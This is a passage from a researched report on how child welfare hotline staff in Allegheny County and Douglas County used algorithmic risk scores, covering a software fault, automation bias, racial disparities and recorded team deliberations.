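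The written explanation was also supposed to let workers report scores that looked wrong. Supervisors often heard nothing back. Workers said the replies that did come tended to explain why the score was right, and some seemed dismissive or even hostile. One worker complained that the staff were "told why we're wrong" when they might have noticed something the algorithm didn't account for. Screeners did misunderstand parts of the model, so the replies may sometimes have been correct. But explaining how the score treats fathers doesn't answer a worker who reports that a father is in jail. Some workers stopped commenting, and workers believed that they now disagreed with the tool less often than before.

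The score mattered more than workers admitted. The clearest example is a screener who told the researchers that the score had never changed their recommendation. During the observations, the same screener had decided to screen out a referral, then saw a high score and switched to screening it in. "I have to recommend it," the screener explained, although the score was too low for a mandatory screen-in.

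One reversal can't show how common this was, and the screener may have made the right decision for the family. But the screener's explanation suggests that they felt bound by the score without being persuaded by it, and that they felt this pressure even on referrals where the county had left the choice open. It is also a reason to be cautious about other workers' claims that the AFST never affects them.

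Caseworkers' workload and complaints were reasons not to follow the score. One screener guessed that following only the AFST would require at least 50 percent more caseworkers. A supervisor described screening in referrals against their own judgment because of the protocol, and said that caseworkers had complained about having to investigate them. The supervisor could not easily explain these decisions, because caseworkers do not see the score. Several workers wanted the tool to help them justify their decisions to the people affected.

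Supervisors still overrode about a quarter of the mandatory screen-ins, according to a 2018 study by Chouldechova and colleagues, as summarized by the Allegheny County Department of Human Services. The study covers the tool's early period, before workers became, by their own account, less inclined to disagree.

### Where workers found the score useful

All four supervisors and four of the nine screeners told Kawakami and colleagues that they used the score when they were unsure what to do. One supervisor described using a high score to decide on a referral that had seemed "iffy". Another found the AFST useful for reports of physical discipline, where it can be hard to decide whether a parent has gone too far. One screener said they were more likely to follow the score when in a hurry.

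It is reasonable for screeners to consult the score when they are undecided or short of time. An undecided screener loses little by giving weight to a score that ranks families better than chance, and one who has no time to read a long file can at least learn from the score that the family may be at high risk. But the score can also make screeners more confident than it should. A family with a score of 17 is more likely than most to have a child removed, but the score doesn't establish whether a particular spanking was abuse. A hurried screener is also the least likely to notice relevant details, such as that the father on the referral is in jail.

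One screener valued the AFST as a check on their own bias. A caller might report a dirty house, and the screener could not always tell whether they were reacting to danger to the child or only to a different idea of how people should live. They gave the score more weight in these cases, including when they suspected that their own views were leading them to underrate a risk. The score does not use the caller's description of the house, but it is not neutral, because its records come partly from earlier decisions by people with their own biases.

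Another screener thought decisions had become more consistent. Before the tool, supervisors' choices had sometimes been surprising. Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince (2019), in *Impact Evaluation of a Predictive Risk Modeling Tool*, found no statistically significant change in consistency across screeners, but their test had little power to detect one and concerned the first version of the AFST. The screener could have been right about the small group of people they worked with.

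### The county's reply

In its 2024 research review, the Allegheny County Department of Human Services accepted much of what the screeners had said in interviews, agreeing that they did not know how the tool calculated its scores, that some felt pressure to follow it, and that they felt their feedback counted for little. The department also agreed that this had undermined their trust. It mainly argued, however, that perceived effects are "often quite different from the actual effects", and it set the workers' doubts beside statistical studies of what changed after 2016.

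Those studies found that the county investigated fewer of the lowest-risk referrals and more of the highest-risk ones once it had the tool. They also found smaller racial gaps. Among the highest-risk referrals, the gap between Black and white children's screen-in rates fell from 10.6 percentage points to 1.8. Among investigated referrals, the gap in rates of removal from home fell from 4.3 points to 1.2.

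These figures come from Rittenhouse and colleagues, who disclose that two of them built the AFST under contract to the county. Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince evaluated the tool independently, and their 2023 study also found that the screening gap had narrowed, in their case by 32 percent. This agreement makes the finding more credible.

Rittenhouse and colleagues found that the gap in screening rates between Black and white families with the same score shrank by 46 percent, while the overall gap shrank by only 19 percent. These results don't show that the workers were wrong to say that disadvantaged families tend to score higher. That can be true even while staff treat Black and white families with the same score more alike. Rittenhouse and colleagues don't say whether the tool left families better off.

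The department also cites research showing that screeners' decisions moved closer to the predicted risk of removal. This is an improvement if removal within two years is the right thing to predict, which some screeners disputed. Kawakami and colleagues warn that such comparisons can measure workers' performance on a task they are not trying to do. The department calls the evidence inconclusive on whether the tool led the county to open more cases after investigation.

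The complaints about management concern how the office worked, including whether an analytics team discussed overrides every month and what reply a supervisor got to a comment. Measured effects on outcomes don't resolve them. The county could narrow racial gaps with the tool and still handle its staff's objections badly. The main conclusions in the department's shorter web summary, *Evaluation Findings on the Use of Predictive Risk Models in Child Welfare*, include the changes in screening and the finding that workers use the score with caution, but not the complaints about pressure and feedback.

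### What has changed since

In the 2024 review, the Allegheny County Department of Human Services set out plans that match several of the workers' complaints. It said it would build a training module for new staff on the science behind the AFST and how to use it, and give screeners feedback on which kinds of override improve or weaken decisions. It also planned to change the display, perhaps by showing separate scores for several outcomes, and to study the tool's effect on child safety. Separate scores might ease the dispute over the two-year target if one of them predicted harm in the near future. Feedback on overrides would help only if the county judged screeners' decisions by what happened to the child, and not simply by whether they matched the score.

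The public record up to late 2026 doesn't show whether the county carried out these plans. Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *2025 Strategic Initiatives* (2025) lists twelve projects, including crisis teams to accompany child welfare caseworkers, but none concerns the AFST or screener training. A training module could easily be too small to appear on such a list. In October 2026 the county's web page still described the tool as in use and didn't mention new training or a new display.

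In April 2019, the low-risk protocol covered referrals with scores of 1 to 10 where every child was at least 12. By April 2024, it covered scores of 1 to 12 where every child was at least seven. A score of 12 on a referral whose youngest child is eight, once a puzzling number in the middle of the scale, now comes with a low-risk label and a preselected screen-out. This gives screeners the direction they lacked, but it doesn't explain the score any further.

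It is less clear which model produces the scores. Allegheny County describes only two versions on its page of AFST documents, but the 2024 review labels a set of scores from July 2019 to December 2020 "AFST V3". Researchers may have calculated those scores afterward, since Rittenhouse and colleagues used a newer version of the model to rescore old referrals. If screeners were already using a third version by then, the workers whom Kawakami's team met in about 2021 had it too, and comparing their beliefs with Version 2's variables is less reliable than it seems.

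The department has also lost Erin Dalton, the director who oversaw the 2024 review. The Pittsburgh news outlet Public Source reported that she left in 2026 for a similar job in New York City and that her farewell email to staff listed the wider use of predictive analytics in child protection among the department's achievements. Her deputy Alex Jutca, an economist who had run the department's analytics office, became interim director and still held the post in August 2026, when the county scheduled its *Needs-Based Plan and Budget Public Hearing*.

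## Allegheny County: what workers did when the score was wrong

The supervisor who saw a score fall from 14 to 7 could not tell whether the tool had made a mistake, but researchers can identify many mistakes from the AFST's first years. A software fault caused the tool to show screeners many scores that differed from what its model should have produced, and the county later recalculated those scores with the right inputs. Comparing the two sets shows how far staff followed the wrong scores. An agency could hardly run such a test on purpose, because it would have to give staff false scores about real children.

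### A fault that turned records into zeros

*A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) describes the fault. When a screener ran the AFST, the software looked up facts about the family in the county's databases, and for some variables the lookup wrongly returned a zero. The model itself worked as designed, but it could score a father who had been in the county jail twice as if he had never been there.

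The shown score is the one that appeared on screen during the call. The correctly computed score is the one the tool should have shown, obtained by rerunning the model on the same referral with the right inputs. It is still only a prediction from records and can be wrong about a child, so a screener who acts against it has not necessarily made a mistake.

In 2022 Fogliato, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova published a reanalysis, *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, with the same main title as the earlier study. They sorted 10,946 referrals from August 2016 to December 2017 by whether the score shown to workers was too low (53 percent), too high (24 percent) or exactly right (22 percent). Most errors were small, but the score was off by more than five points in about 10 percent of cases.

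Small errors still mattered near the top of the scale because, at the time, a referral that scored 18 or more on the removal model was labeled a "mandatory screen-in", the forerunner of the high-risk protocol. 2,849 referrals qualified for the label based on correctly computed scores, but 1,958 of them (69 percent) did not display it. Another 41 referrals displayed it wrongly.

Cheng and Chouldechova (2022) report in *Heterogeneity in Algorithm-Assisted Decision-Making* that the fault was not repaired until February 2019, two and a half years after the launch, and that screeners did not know about it. Until then, screeners who taught themselves the tool by guessing its scores were often checking their guesses against wrong scores.

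### How screeners responded to the wrong scores

De-Arteaga and colleagues studied 11,802 referrals from the first 17 months of the tool's use. They left out referrals that had no score, those that the law required the county to investigate, and those about families with an open investigation, because the score could not have affected these decisions.

The researchers first checked whether staff decisions had changed after the tool's launch, and found that they had. The county still investigated about 45 percent of referrals, probably because its number of investigators was limited, but it chose different referrals. Among those whose correctly computed score met the mandatory threshold, the screen-in rate rose from 58 percent before the launch to 71 percent after it.

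The researchers then compared referrals with similar displayed scores. Among those shown as 11 to 15, staff screened in almost 60 percent of the referrals whose displayed score was too low and about 30 percent of the others. If staff had relied on the displayed score alone, the two rates would have been the same.

Later investigations support these decisions. Among the referrals from this band that staff screened in, the agency opened a case for services in more than half of the underestimated ones, compared with 15 percent of the others. The investigators had not seen the score, so they were not simply copying the model, though they may have relied on some of the same family records.

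Staff were less successful with scores that were too high. Over most of the scale, they screened in overestimated referrals about as often as correctly scored referrals with the same displayed score, which suggests that they did not notice the lower risk. At the top of the scale, however, staff screened in 66 percent of all referrals shown as mandatory, but 57 percent of those labeled mandatory by mistake.

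De-Arteaga and colleagues took this last difference as a sign that people were more likely to override the tool when it was wrong. The evidence is weak because the difference between 57 and 66 percent is roughly four decisions, if their sample contained about as many wrongly labeled referrals as the 41 in the later count.

### What the reanalysis added

Fogliato and colleagues used a regression to compare referrals with the same correctly computed score, adjusting for the month, the screener and the types of allegation. In their somewhat different sample, the screen-in rate for referrals that met the mandatory threshold rose by 12 percentage points, from 65 to 77 percent, instead of by 13, from 58 to 71.

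In this comparison, referrals whose score was too low had about 1.7 times the odds of being screened in compared with correctly scored referrals. Screeners did more than correct for the error. If they had only corrected for it, they would have treated an 18 shown as a 12 like any other 18, and the odds would have been equal.

The likely explanation is that the errors were not random. Fogliato and colleagues could predict their size from other facts about a referral, with moderate success. The faulty lookup turned counts into zeros, which changes nothing when the true count is zero, so families with long histories were more exposed to it. The underestimated referrals also had about 2.8 times the odds of ending in services or a reopened case. They were probably more worrying than even the correct score suggested. If so, part of the gap between 60 and 30 percent reflects differences between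 the families rather than the screeners' skill at recognizing a wrong score.

In the reanalysis, the odds of being screened in were also about 2.4 times as high for referrals that got the label by mistake as for unlabeled referrals with similar correct scores. Investigations of the mislabeled referrals led to services less often. With only 41 such referrals, neither result met the strict standard set for statistical significance. The researchers describe a slight tendency toward automation bias in cases where closing the referral needed a supervisor's approval.

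This finding can be consistent with the earlier paper, in which staff appeared to resist the mistaken labels, because the two papers use different comparisons. Suppose staff screen in 66 of every 100 correctly labeled referrals, 57 of every 100 wrongly labeled ones, and 45 of every 100 similar referrals with no label. Staff would then follow the label less often when it is wrong, but it would still lead to 12 extra investigations for every 100 wrongly labeled referrals.

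Referrals that qualified for the mandatory label were screened in at about the same rate whether or not they displayed it. Most did not display it, so the label can't account for most of the rise in investigations of high-risk families after August 2016. Fogliato and colleagues point out that many of the referrals without the label still displayed fairly high scores. They also suggest that the tool made screeners pay more attention to family history in general. If so, part of the tool's influence came from changing how screeners read the files and did not depend on the score being right.

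Some other change in the office could also have caused the rise. The researchers knew of no new policy at the time, and they found no earlier upward trend when they compared 2015 with the first half of 2016. The tool is therefore the most likely cause, but the county introduced it for all referrals at once, so there was no group without it for comparison.

### Correcting a score without knowing it was wrong

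Screeners did not know about the fault, so they can't have been correcting for it deliberately. But they could still find the right information in the databases they searched, even when the AFST read a zero. A screener might find three earlier referrals and a jail record, decide to recommend an investigation, and then see a score of 12. If the screener keeps to the recommendation, it will look like a skillful correction in the data, even though the screener may never have thought the 12 was wrong.

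Screeners' decisions are weak evidence of how they reasoned, as an invented example shows. Three screeners handle many referrals that all display a score of 12. The score is right for half of the referrals, but the model should have given the other half an 18.

| Screener's approach | Screened in when 12 is right | Screened in when 18 is right |
|---|---|---|
| Follows the score | 30% | 30% |
| Reads the file and ignores the score | 30% | 60% |
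| Reads the file and recognizes that the score is wrong | 30% | 60% |

The Allegheny results rule out a staff made up entirely of people like the first screener, but they can't distinguish the second from the third. Decisions changed after the launch, which suggests that the staff as a whole did not ignore the tool, but individual screeners could have ignored it when the file already seemed clear. Fogliato and colleagues say that their method can show the absence of automation bias better than its presence.

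The results therefore apply mainly to one kind of error, in which the software misreads a record that the worker can read correctly. Screeners would have been much less able to catch an error in the county's own file, since they and the model would both have relied on it. Reading the file also would not reveal that the model gave too much weight to a father's old conviction.

Recalculated scores are also an imperfect standard. De-Arteaga and colleagues note that some differences between the two scores had nothing to do with the zeros. Information about a case can change after the call, for example when someone identifies a different person as the alleged perpetrator. An investigation can uncover such information. If staff screened a referral in and investigators then added damaging facts to the family's record, the recalculated score could rise, and the original score would look too low because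 of the decision to screen in. The researchers thought these later changes affected scores less than the zeros did, but they don't report results with the changes removed.

Because the AFST gave no reasons for a score, a screener could not see that the tool had counted no jail stays for a man who had two. De-Arteaga and colleagues think that a list of inputs might have exposed the fault. They also warn that screeners might have trusted the list and stopped checking the original records, which was their protection against such faults. The outcome probably depends on whether screeners read the file before or after the list.

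### New and experienced screeners

Screeners who started before the tool's launch in August 2016 had learned to judge referrals from the records alone. De-Arteaga and colleagues wondered whether people hired later would resist wrong scores as well. Cheng and Chouldechova tested this with 28,736 referrals from December 2016 to December 2019. They counted 11 senior screeners, who had each handled at least 300 referrals both before and after the launch, and 16 junior screeners, who had started after it and each handled at least 300. Another 49 people, who worked at the hotline only occasionally or briefly, took about a quarter of the referrals.

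Junior screeners' decisions tracked the score slightly more closely than senior screeners' did. After adjustment for referral details, each extra point on the shown score raised the chance of a screen-in by about 0.8 percentage points for senior screeners and 1.1 for junior ones. Between the bottom and top of the scale, the difference was about 15 percentage points for senior screeners and 21 for junior ones. The decisions of temporary staff, who had the least practice with the tool, tracked the score no more closely than those of senior screeners.

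Senior screeners sent more referrals for investigation at every level of the score, and this difference was larger. They may have been more cautious or received harder cases. Supervisors told the researchers that they sometimes gave complex referrals to experienced staff, although the average referral scores were almost the same across groups.

Junior screeners did about as well as senior ones when the score was too low. Among referrals without the mandatory label, staff screened in those with an underestimated score more often than those with a correct score of the same size. The gap was about 14 percentage points for senior screeners, 15 for junior screeners and 14 for temporary staff, and the differences between the groups are well within the range of chance. The researchers also found no clear difference in how supervisors treated labeled referrals from the three groups.

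This is reassuring about the new staff, and it fits the idea that access to the records mattered more than long experience. But the junior screeners worked alongside people who had done the job without a score, in an office where colleagues discussed difficult referrals. The study can't show how well a hotline would work once all of those experienced staff had left. It also can't show whether being closer to the score made junior screeners' decisions better or worse, because Cheng and Chouldechova had no reliable measure of which children had been maltreated.

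### Workers compared with the tool alone

Overrides also affect how evenly a county treats Black and white families. In *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions*, Hao-Fei Cheng (not the Cheng who studied experience), Stapleton and colleagues (2022) compared the staff's real decisions with a hypothetical rule based only on the score, which would investigate every referral scoring 15 or more and close the rest.

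Just before the paper was published, the county told the researchers that its own analysis used different data, which better identified individual children and families with open cases. Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues (2022) repeated the work with this data in *Extended Analysis of "How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions"*. The table shows the percentage of children screened in under each analysis.

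| Who decides | Original: Black / white | Original gap | Extended: Black / white | Extended gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Staff before the AFST | 52.5 / 41.2 | 11.3 points | 50.5 / 42.7 | 7.8 points |
| Staff with the AFST | 61.8 / 52.8 | 9.0 points | 50.2 / 43.1 | 7.1 points |
| AFST alone | 71.0 / 51.0 | 20.0 points | 67.9 / 50.0 | 17.9 points |

The main result held with the better data. The tool alone would have produced a gap of 17.9 percentage points, whereas staff using it produced a gap of 7.1 points.

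The original paper also reported that the tool alone would have been more accurate than the staff, by 51.0 to 46.5 percent, but in the extended analysis the staff were more accurate, by 50.4 to 48.4 percent. Stapleton and colleagues no longer think the data show which was more accurate. Their measure of accuracy was crude. It counted a screen-in as correct if the child was later removed from home or reported again within a short period, and the decision to investigate can itself affect whether those things happen.

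The cutoff of 15 makes the tool look somewhat worse. Cheng and colleagues chose it partly so that the imaginary hotline would investigate about as many children as the real one. In the new data, however, the imaginary hotline would investigate about 59 percent of the Black and white children, while staff investigated about 47 percent. The cutoff also gave the second-largest gap of any between 10 and 20, although staff had a smaller gap than the tool at every cutoff the researchers tried.

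Fogliato and colleagues avoided this problem by holding the number of investigations constant. They found that the tool alone would have screened in 66 percent of referrals involving a Black child and 51 percent of the others, a gap of 15 percentage points, while the staff's gap was 9 points. They used the scores staff saw, whereas Cheng and colleagues used corrected ones. Both analyses found a smaller gap in staff decisions than in the tool's.

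Overrides can narrow the racial gap without making decisions fairer. A screener who tossed a coin for every referral would leave no racial gap, and one who tossed a coin for half of them and used the cutoff for the rest would halve the tool's gap. Departing from the score for any reason unconnected with race tends to have this effect. To call the overrides fair, one would also have to know that the families whose referrals staff closed were safe.

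In interviews, workers gave reasons that explain the smaller racial gap better than chance does. Black families in the county tend to have more contact with public agencies, so workers who discounted scores that seemed to rest on such contact would narrow the gap even if they never thought about race. One supervisor said the smaller gap was "not the intention, just the outcome". But five screeners said they did consider a family's race, to allow for bias in who gets reported.

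The researchers held these interviews in July 2021, after showing the workers statistics on race and screening, and asked about decisions from 2016 to 2018. Some of the workers had probably not made any of those decisions. The explanation is still plausible, and Fogliato and colleagues offer some support for it. They found that staff responded to score differences in much the same way for Black and white families, and concluded that the smaller gap came from the other things staff considered.

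The fault affected Black and white families differently. Cheng and Chouldechova found that scores were more often too high for white children and too low for Black children. Among referrals with the same displayed score, staff were 3.5 percentage points more likely to screen in those about Black children. The difference fell to 0.2 points once the researchers took account of which scores were wrong. Comparing decisions by displayed score alone would therefore suggest bias against Black families, although much of the difference came from errors in the scores.

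After the repair, a difference of 5.5 points at the same score shrank to 0.7 when the researchers adjusted for the allegations and other details of the referral. This suggests that screeners were responding to the content of the reports. The reports themselves could still have been biased, and Cheng and Chouldechova acknowledge that race could also affect decisions through the historical records.

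### Before and after the tool

In the journal version of their before-and-after study, published in July 2026, Rittenhouse and colleagues compared general protective service referrals from 2010 to September 2019. Before the launch, staff screened in referrals involving Black children 10.9 percentage points more often than referrals involving only white children. The tool reduced this gap by 3.3 points, or about 30 percent, compared with 19 percent in the 2023 version.

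They also found that the gap in removals from home within three months fell by about 1.7 points, or 48 percent. For this result, they could use abuse reports that the law requires the county to investigate, whatever the score, as a comparison group. If a wider effort to treat families more equally had narrowed the gap, it should have affected those reports too. They could not make the same comparison for screening decisions, because the county investigates all of those reports.

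The researchers now argue that both Black and white children benefited. By their measure, the county closed fewer referrals without investigation when the child was later removed from home, and investigated fewer when the child was not removed. The measure assumes that a removal shows an investigation was needed, and some screeners rejected that assumption.

Cheng and colleagues compared staff who had the tool with the tool alone, and found that workers reduced the tool's racial gap. Rittenhouse and colleagues compared staff who had the tool with staff before they had it, and found that the tool reduced the workers' gap. Both findings can be true. If the gap was 11 points for staff alone, 18 for the tool alone and 8 for the two together, each reduced the other's gap. This could happen if the score prompted screeners to reconsider their first impressions, while the screeners noticed facts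 that the model could not use.

The comparison with the tool alone is useful for judging what the staff contribute, and it matters to any agency that might put more pressure on workers to follow the score. Rittenhouse and colleagues dismiss it as purely theoretical because the county never meant the AFST to work without people, which is a fair description of the county's policy.

The studies disagree more about the change over time. Fogliato and colleagues found a gap of 9 points both before and after the launch, and concluded that the tool had not affected it. Stapleton and colleagues' figures show a fall of only 0.7 points. Cheng and colleagues had already warned that other changes in law and practice around the same time made it hard to attribute any reduction to the tool. The 2026 study found a larger effect using data from a longer period, which gives a better picture of the earlier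 trend but also includes the tool's second version.

The fault may explain part of the difference. Rittenhouse and colleagues found that the gap narrowed mainly among high-risk referrals, where the county's default was to investigate. (*Better Together?* (2025), which describes a field experiment elsewhere, found that it narrowed among low-risk children instead.) For at least the first 17 months, most referrals that qualified for that default did not display the label. The two studies that found little or no change cover mainly those months, while the 2026 study also includes eight months after the repair. If the label narrowed the gap, the two earlier studies were less likely to detect the effect because the label was usually missing. Separate estimates for the months before and after February 2019 would help to settle the question.

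## Douglas County: recorded team meetings with a new risk score

Most of what researchers know about how Allegheny's screeners reason comes from the screeners' own accounts, but Douglas County, Colorado, let researchers film its staff making decisions. Teams make most screening decisions there, so workers have to explain their reasons to each other aloud. Martin Eiermann, Maria Fitzpatrick, Katharine Sadowski and Christopher Wildeman analyzed transcripts of 41 of these meetings, held soon after the county began giving some teams a risk score. Teams that received the score looked at it as instructed but almost always kept the decision they had already reached.

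### A score that came after the discussion

Douglas County is a wealthy suburb of Denver. Each morning two or three "RED" (Read, Evaluate, Direct) teams go through the referrals that arrived the day before. A team has at least one supervisor and two caseworkers, and its members change daily. They look up the family's past contact with child welfare and the courts, read the new report and discuss whether to investigate.

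The county added the Douglas County Decision Aide (DCDA) to this process in February 2019. *Implementing a Child Welfare Decision Aide in Douglas County* (Vaithianathan, Dinh and colleagues, 2019) describes a tool much like the AFST. It too uses LASSO to predict whether a child will enter care within two years, and gives each referral the highest score among its children.

The developers assembled 501 predictors and removed the 41 that concerned race. The remaining 460 cover public benefits (218), the family's history with child welfare (155), age and gender (51), the people named on the current referral (26), and active court and child welfare cases (10). None covers what the caller has just alleged or a parent's adult criminal record.

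The developers set the 20 score bands using families from across greater Denver. Families in Douglas County tend to be at lower risk, so low scores are more common there. At the time of the recordings, children who scored below 9 had less than a 5 percent chance of entering care within two years, and those who scored 20 had a 35 percent chance. The screen showed the score on a dial, next to a chart of the placement rate at every score. Allegheny's screeners saw a colored bar without these rates.

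Before the launch, the county and the developers debated when a team should see the score. Showing it first might save time and make workers less likely to look only for evidence that fitted their first impression. But some feared that a team that saw a high score first would screen the referral in without further thought. The county tried both orders over four weeks and chose to show the score only after the team had reached a preliminary decision.

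About three months before the launch, staff had also practiced on old cases. They strongly agreed that the scores helped them look beyond the allegation and consider the family's history, and several times they pointed out how a score would have changed their thinking. The recordings allow a comparison between those expectations and real meetings.

### Three hours of training

All the workers attended a three-hour training session. The trainers outlined how the developers had built the model, but spent much of the time on policy and on practice cases. They told staff that the scores were based on past child welfare and benefit records, not on the current allegations, and did not determine the decision.

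Wildeman and colleagues report that one person in the room could usually explain what a score meant, but that workers had limited knowledge of how the scores worked. One caseworker could say only that a high score meant a lot of risk factors. Some did not know which records the tool used, and some admitted that they had not read the training materials. Others compared the materials to papers in graduate school, where students skip everything between the introduction and the results.

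Douglas County held a single session before launch to tell staff where the data came from. There were no reminders on the screen, and many workers still did not know. This seems to have left them in much the same position as a policy of secrecy would have, such as the one in Allegheny, where managers deliberately kept details from screeners.

### What the recordings contain

The researchers filmed 52 meetings, but only 41 of the recordings saved properly. These cover 207 referrals, with one to ten per meeting. Teams spent about 12 minutes on a referral on average, with a range of one to 40 minutes. They typically spent three minutes on the family's history, four and a half on the new report and just under three on their first deliberation.

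The county randomly assigned teams to work with or without the DCDA score, so only some of the 207 referrals went to a team that could see it. Even those teams had no score for referrals that arrived after 5 p.m., because the DCDA ran once a day at the close of business. Wildeman and colleagues don't report how many referrals had a score, so it's hard to judge how common any response was.

They could tell speakers apart within a meeting, by their clothing for example, but could not follow a person from one meeting to the next. Only about 40 staff took turns on the teams. A few talkative skeptics could therefore account for many of the remarks.

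### Scores that agreed and scores in the middle

When the score matched the team's view, workers acknowledged it and moved on. One worker said a low score "makes sense" after a decision to screen out. The researchers found no case in which anyone questioned a score that agreed with the team's view.

A score that matches the team's judgment can still be wrong, or right by accident. Suppose a team closes a referral because the allegation is trivial, and the score is 2 because the family just moved from another state and has no local records. The score adds almost nothing to what the team knows, but it is likely to make the team more confident.

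Workers had little use for scores in the middle of the scale. One team could not decide whether a complicated referral justified an investigation, so they checked the score, which was 8. A worker said that was probably close to how the team felt too. Another worker called a 12 "a very neutral number" and did not know what it meant.

Some of this frustration came from how workers read the scale. An 8 meant less than a 5 percent chance of removal, though it looks close to the middle of a range from 1 to 20. The undecided team could have treated it as a modest reason to close the referral. A 12 ranked above 55 percent of the cases in greater Denver, and probably above a larger share in Douglas County. The chart beside the dial would have helped workers interpret both scores, but they discussed only the score.

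Wildeman and colleagues suggest that workers may have overlooked the chart, or that the placement rates in the middle of the scale were too similar to be useful. The second explanation would partly justify the workers, because a team loses little by ignoring the difference between a 9 and a 12 if the risk differs by only a few percentage points. But a team could not learn from the chart what level of risk justifies an investigation. The county had set no threshold, and the researchers never heard a team propose one.

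### A guess of 8 and a score of 15

Workers in Douglas County guessed scores aloud, as screeners did in Allegheny, but had fewer other ways to learn about the tool. An Allegheny screener could change a referral and rerun the AFST within minutes, but the DCDA ran only once a day, so a team could not do this during a meeting. Workers also guessed scores for referrals that had arrived too late to get one, and never found out whether they were right.

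In one exchange, somebody asks for the score and a worker guesses 8. A colleague calls that a fair guess, then reads out the real score, 15. Someone asks whether the family has a history and is told it's not too bad. The worker who guessed then decides to "stick with 8".

Asking about history was a sensible check, because the model does rely heavily on past child welfare contact. Workers expected families with long records to score high and families without them to score low. When a family with little history scored 15, either the workers' theory was incomplete or something was wrong with the score.

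The theory could have been incomplete in several ways. Nearly half of the predictors concern public benefits, which nobody mentions in the published exchange. A half-sibling with a record in another household could have produced the 15, since a referral receives the highest score of any child on it. The history of another adult on the referral could also have raised the score. The screen showed no reasons for the score, so the team could not check any of these possibilities without searching the records again.

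The worker first offered 8 as a prediction of the score, but the screen showed 15. When the worker kept to 8 anyway, it could only be an opinion about how much risk the family posed. A screener in Allegheny who bets on a score and loses learns something about the tool, but this worker treated the wrong prediction as the tool's mistake. The remark may also have been a joke. Wildeman and colleagues don't report what the team decided or what later happened to the child, so readers can't tell whether 8 or 15 was more accurate.

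### Criminal records that the model did not use

Teams looked up parents' court records and the family's child welfare history in the same step, and called both "priors". They expected a family with many priors to score high. One worker imagined that a score would be "pretty high" because a parent had been involved with the criminal justice system, but the DCDA had no data on parents' criminal cases.

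Workers could keep believing this folk theory because, as in Allegheny, guessing a score correctly didn't show them which records had counted. Parents with criminal records may well also have child welfare records, which the model does use.

The mistake matters when the two kinds of record differ. Suppose the father in one family has four convictions but nobody has reported the family to the agency, while the parents in another have no convictions but the agency has received six reports about them. Workers who add up the priors might expect similar scores, but the model would probably score the second family much higher. A team that sees a low score for the first family might then feel reassured about the father's convictions, thinking the tool has already accounted for them.

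One team came close to this kind of error while discussing a child who had been hurt in an altercation with their mother. The family had several criminal justice priors. A worker said the team would investigate regardless of the score, and guessed that without those priors it "would be a 1", because the tool had no information about the injury. The worker was right that the tool lacked this information, but the criminal priors could not have raised the score, so some other factor must have.

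The theory was right about some kinds of court records. Vaithianathan and colleagues list five predictors based on past juvenile justice cases, and others based on active court cases. A teenager's juvenile case could therefore count toward the score even though a parent's adult conviction did not. A worker would have needed the full list of predictors to know this.

Workers had other beliefs that conflicted with what the trainers had told them. They thought the score was especially sensitive to parents' drinking, allegations of sexual abuse and abuse allegations about young children. In one case they attributed a high score to alcohol and argued that the tool had no information that the parents had been sober for two weeks. But if the drinking appeared only in the new report, the tool had no information about it either. Earlier reports about drinking could have affected the score, so the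 workers may have been partly right.

### Explaining away a score that disagreed

Workers talked most about the score when it contradicted them. Wildeman and colleagues found that in these cases workers usually looked for a fault in the tool instead of reconsidering their decision. They said the score depended too much on the past, gave too much weight to particular risk factors, or left out the circumstances of the case.

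Many of these objections were reasonable. Workers justified four decisions to screen out by noting that the family already had a social worker or that the parents had already been referred to a substance abuse counselor. In another case, they thought a score was too high because it reflected old allegations against a biological parent the child did not stay with overnight. The allegations that worried the team concerned a new stepparent, a change that a model built on past records can easily miss.

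Other explanations were weaker. One team screened out a referral that scored 19 because the concerns about the parents' substance use were in the past and the agency had already investigated them. That is a good reason to doubt that the parents are using drugs today. But the model uses this kind of history to predict removal over the next two years, and families with similar records had often later had a child removed, so the team needed some reason to think that this family was different.

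Another referral with a score of 19 involved suspected neglect. A worker argued that the score was too high because the boy was not malnourished, had soap, even if only in small pieces, and had eventually made it home from school. Those facts are relevant to whether the current report describes neglect, which the team had to decide first, but much less relevant to the two-year risk that the score predicts.

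Workers made these objections only when they disagreed with the score, which is the clearest sign of bias. If the tool relies too much on history, a low score for a family with no history deserves as much suspicion as a high score for a family with a long history. Workers sometimes said that a score was low only because the family had no history, but they did not criticize low scores that supported their own decisions to screen out.

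The order of the meeting may have encouraged this. Once colleagues have spent ten minutes reaching a decision together, finding a flaw in the score is easier than starting again. The county had hoped that showing the score last would promote critical thinking, but in the recordings the workers directed much of that thinking at the tool. It's impossible to tell from the transcripts whether seeing the score first would have been better, because every team with access to it saw it last.

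The teams consulted the score, as their instructions required, and treated it as something to discuss. Wildeman and colleagues did not find that workers resisted the tool on principle or saw it as a threat to their authority.

### Two changed decisions

A high score changed the final decision in only two cases. The first referral alleged physical abuse but lacked important details, and the team had decided to screen it out. After seeing the score of 16, one worker urged the others to reconsider the child's lacerations, which might have been scratches, though nobody had been able to rule out abuse. The score contained no information about the lacerations, but it led the team to take an existing doubt more seriously.

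The second referral alleged sexual abuse. The team had planned to screen it out because the child already had another open referral. A score of 20 made one worker uncomfortable with that plan, so the team messaged the colleagues handling the open referral and proposed combining the two referrals.

Some workers may also have felt pressure from their superiors. One team had decided to screen out a referral but worried that a supervisor would overturn the decision "because of the score". The county did plan to have two managers review high-scoring referrals that a team wanted to close. The worry came up in only one of the discussions the researchers describe, whereas Allegheny's staff spoke of monthly meetings about their overrides.

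### What the statistical test can show

The researchers also tested whether higher scores went with more decisions to investigate. They used a logistic regression, which in its simplest form is:

log-odds of screening in = a + b × score

If b is zero, the score does not help predict the decision. The researchers estimated b at −0.02 (standard error 0.04, p = 0.72), which is well within what chance would produce if there were no association. They took this as confirmation that the scores had not led workers to reconsider, except in isolated cases.

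The result is less informative than it looks, partly because it is imprecise. The data are compatible with values of b from about −0.10 to 0.06. If teams screened in half of the referrals that scored 5, they could have screened in anywhere from 27 to 64 percent of those that scored 15.

Before the launch, between January 2016 and April 2017, the county screened in 46 percent of children whose score would have been 1 and a little under 60 percent of those whose score would have been 20. If the odds rose steadily between those two scores, b would be at most about 0.03, which is within the range. The test therefore could not have distinguished no association from the weak one that existed before anyone saw a score.

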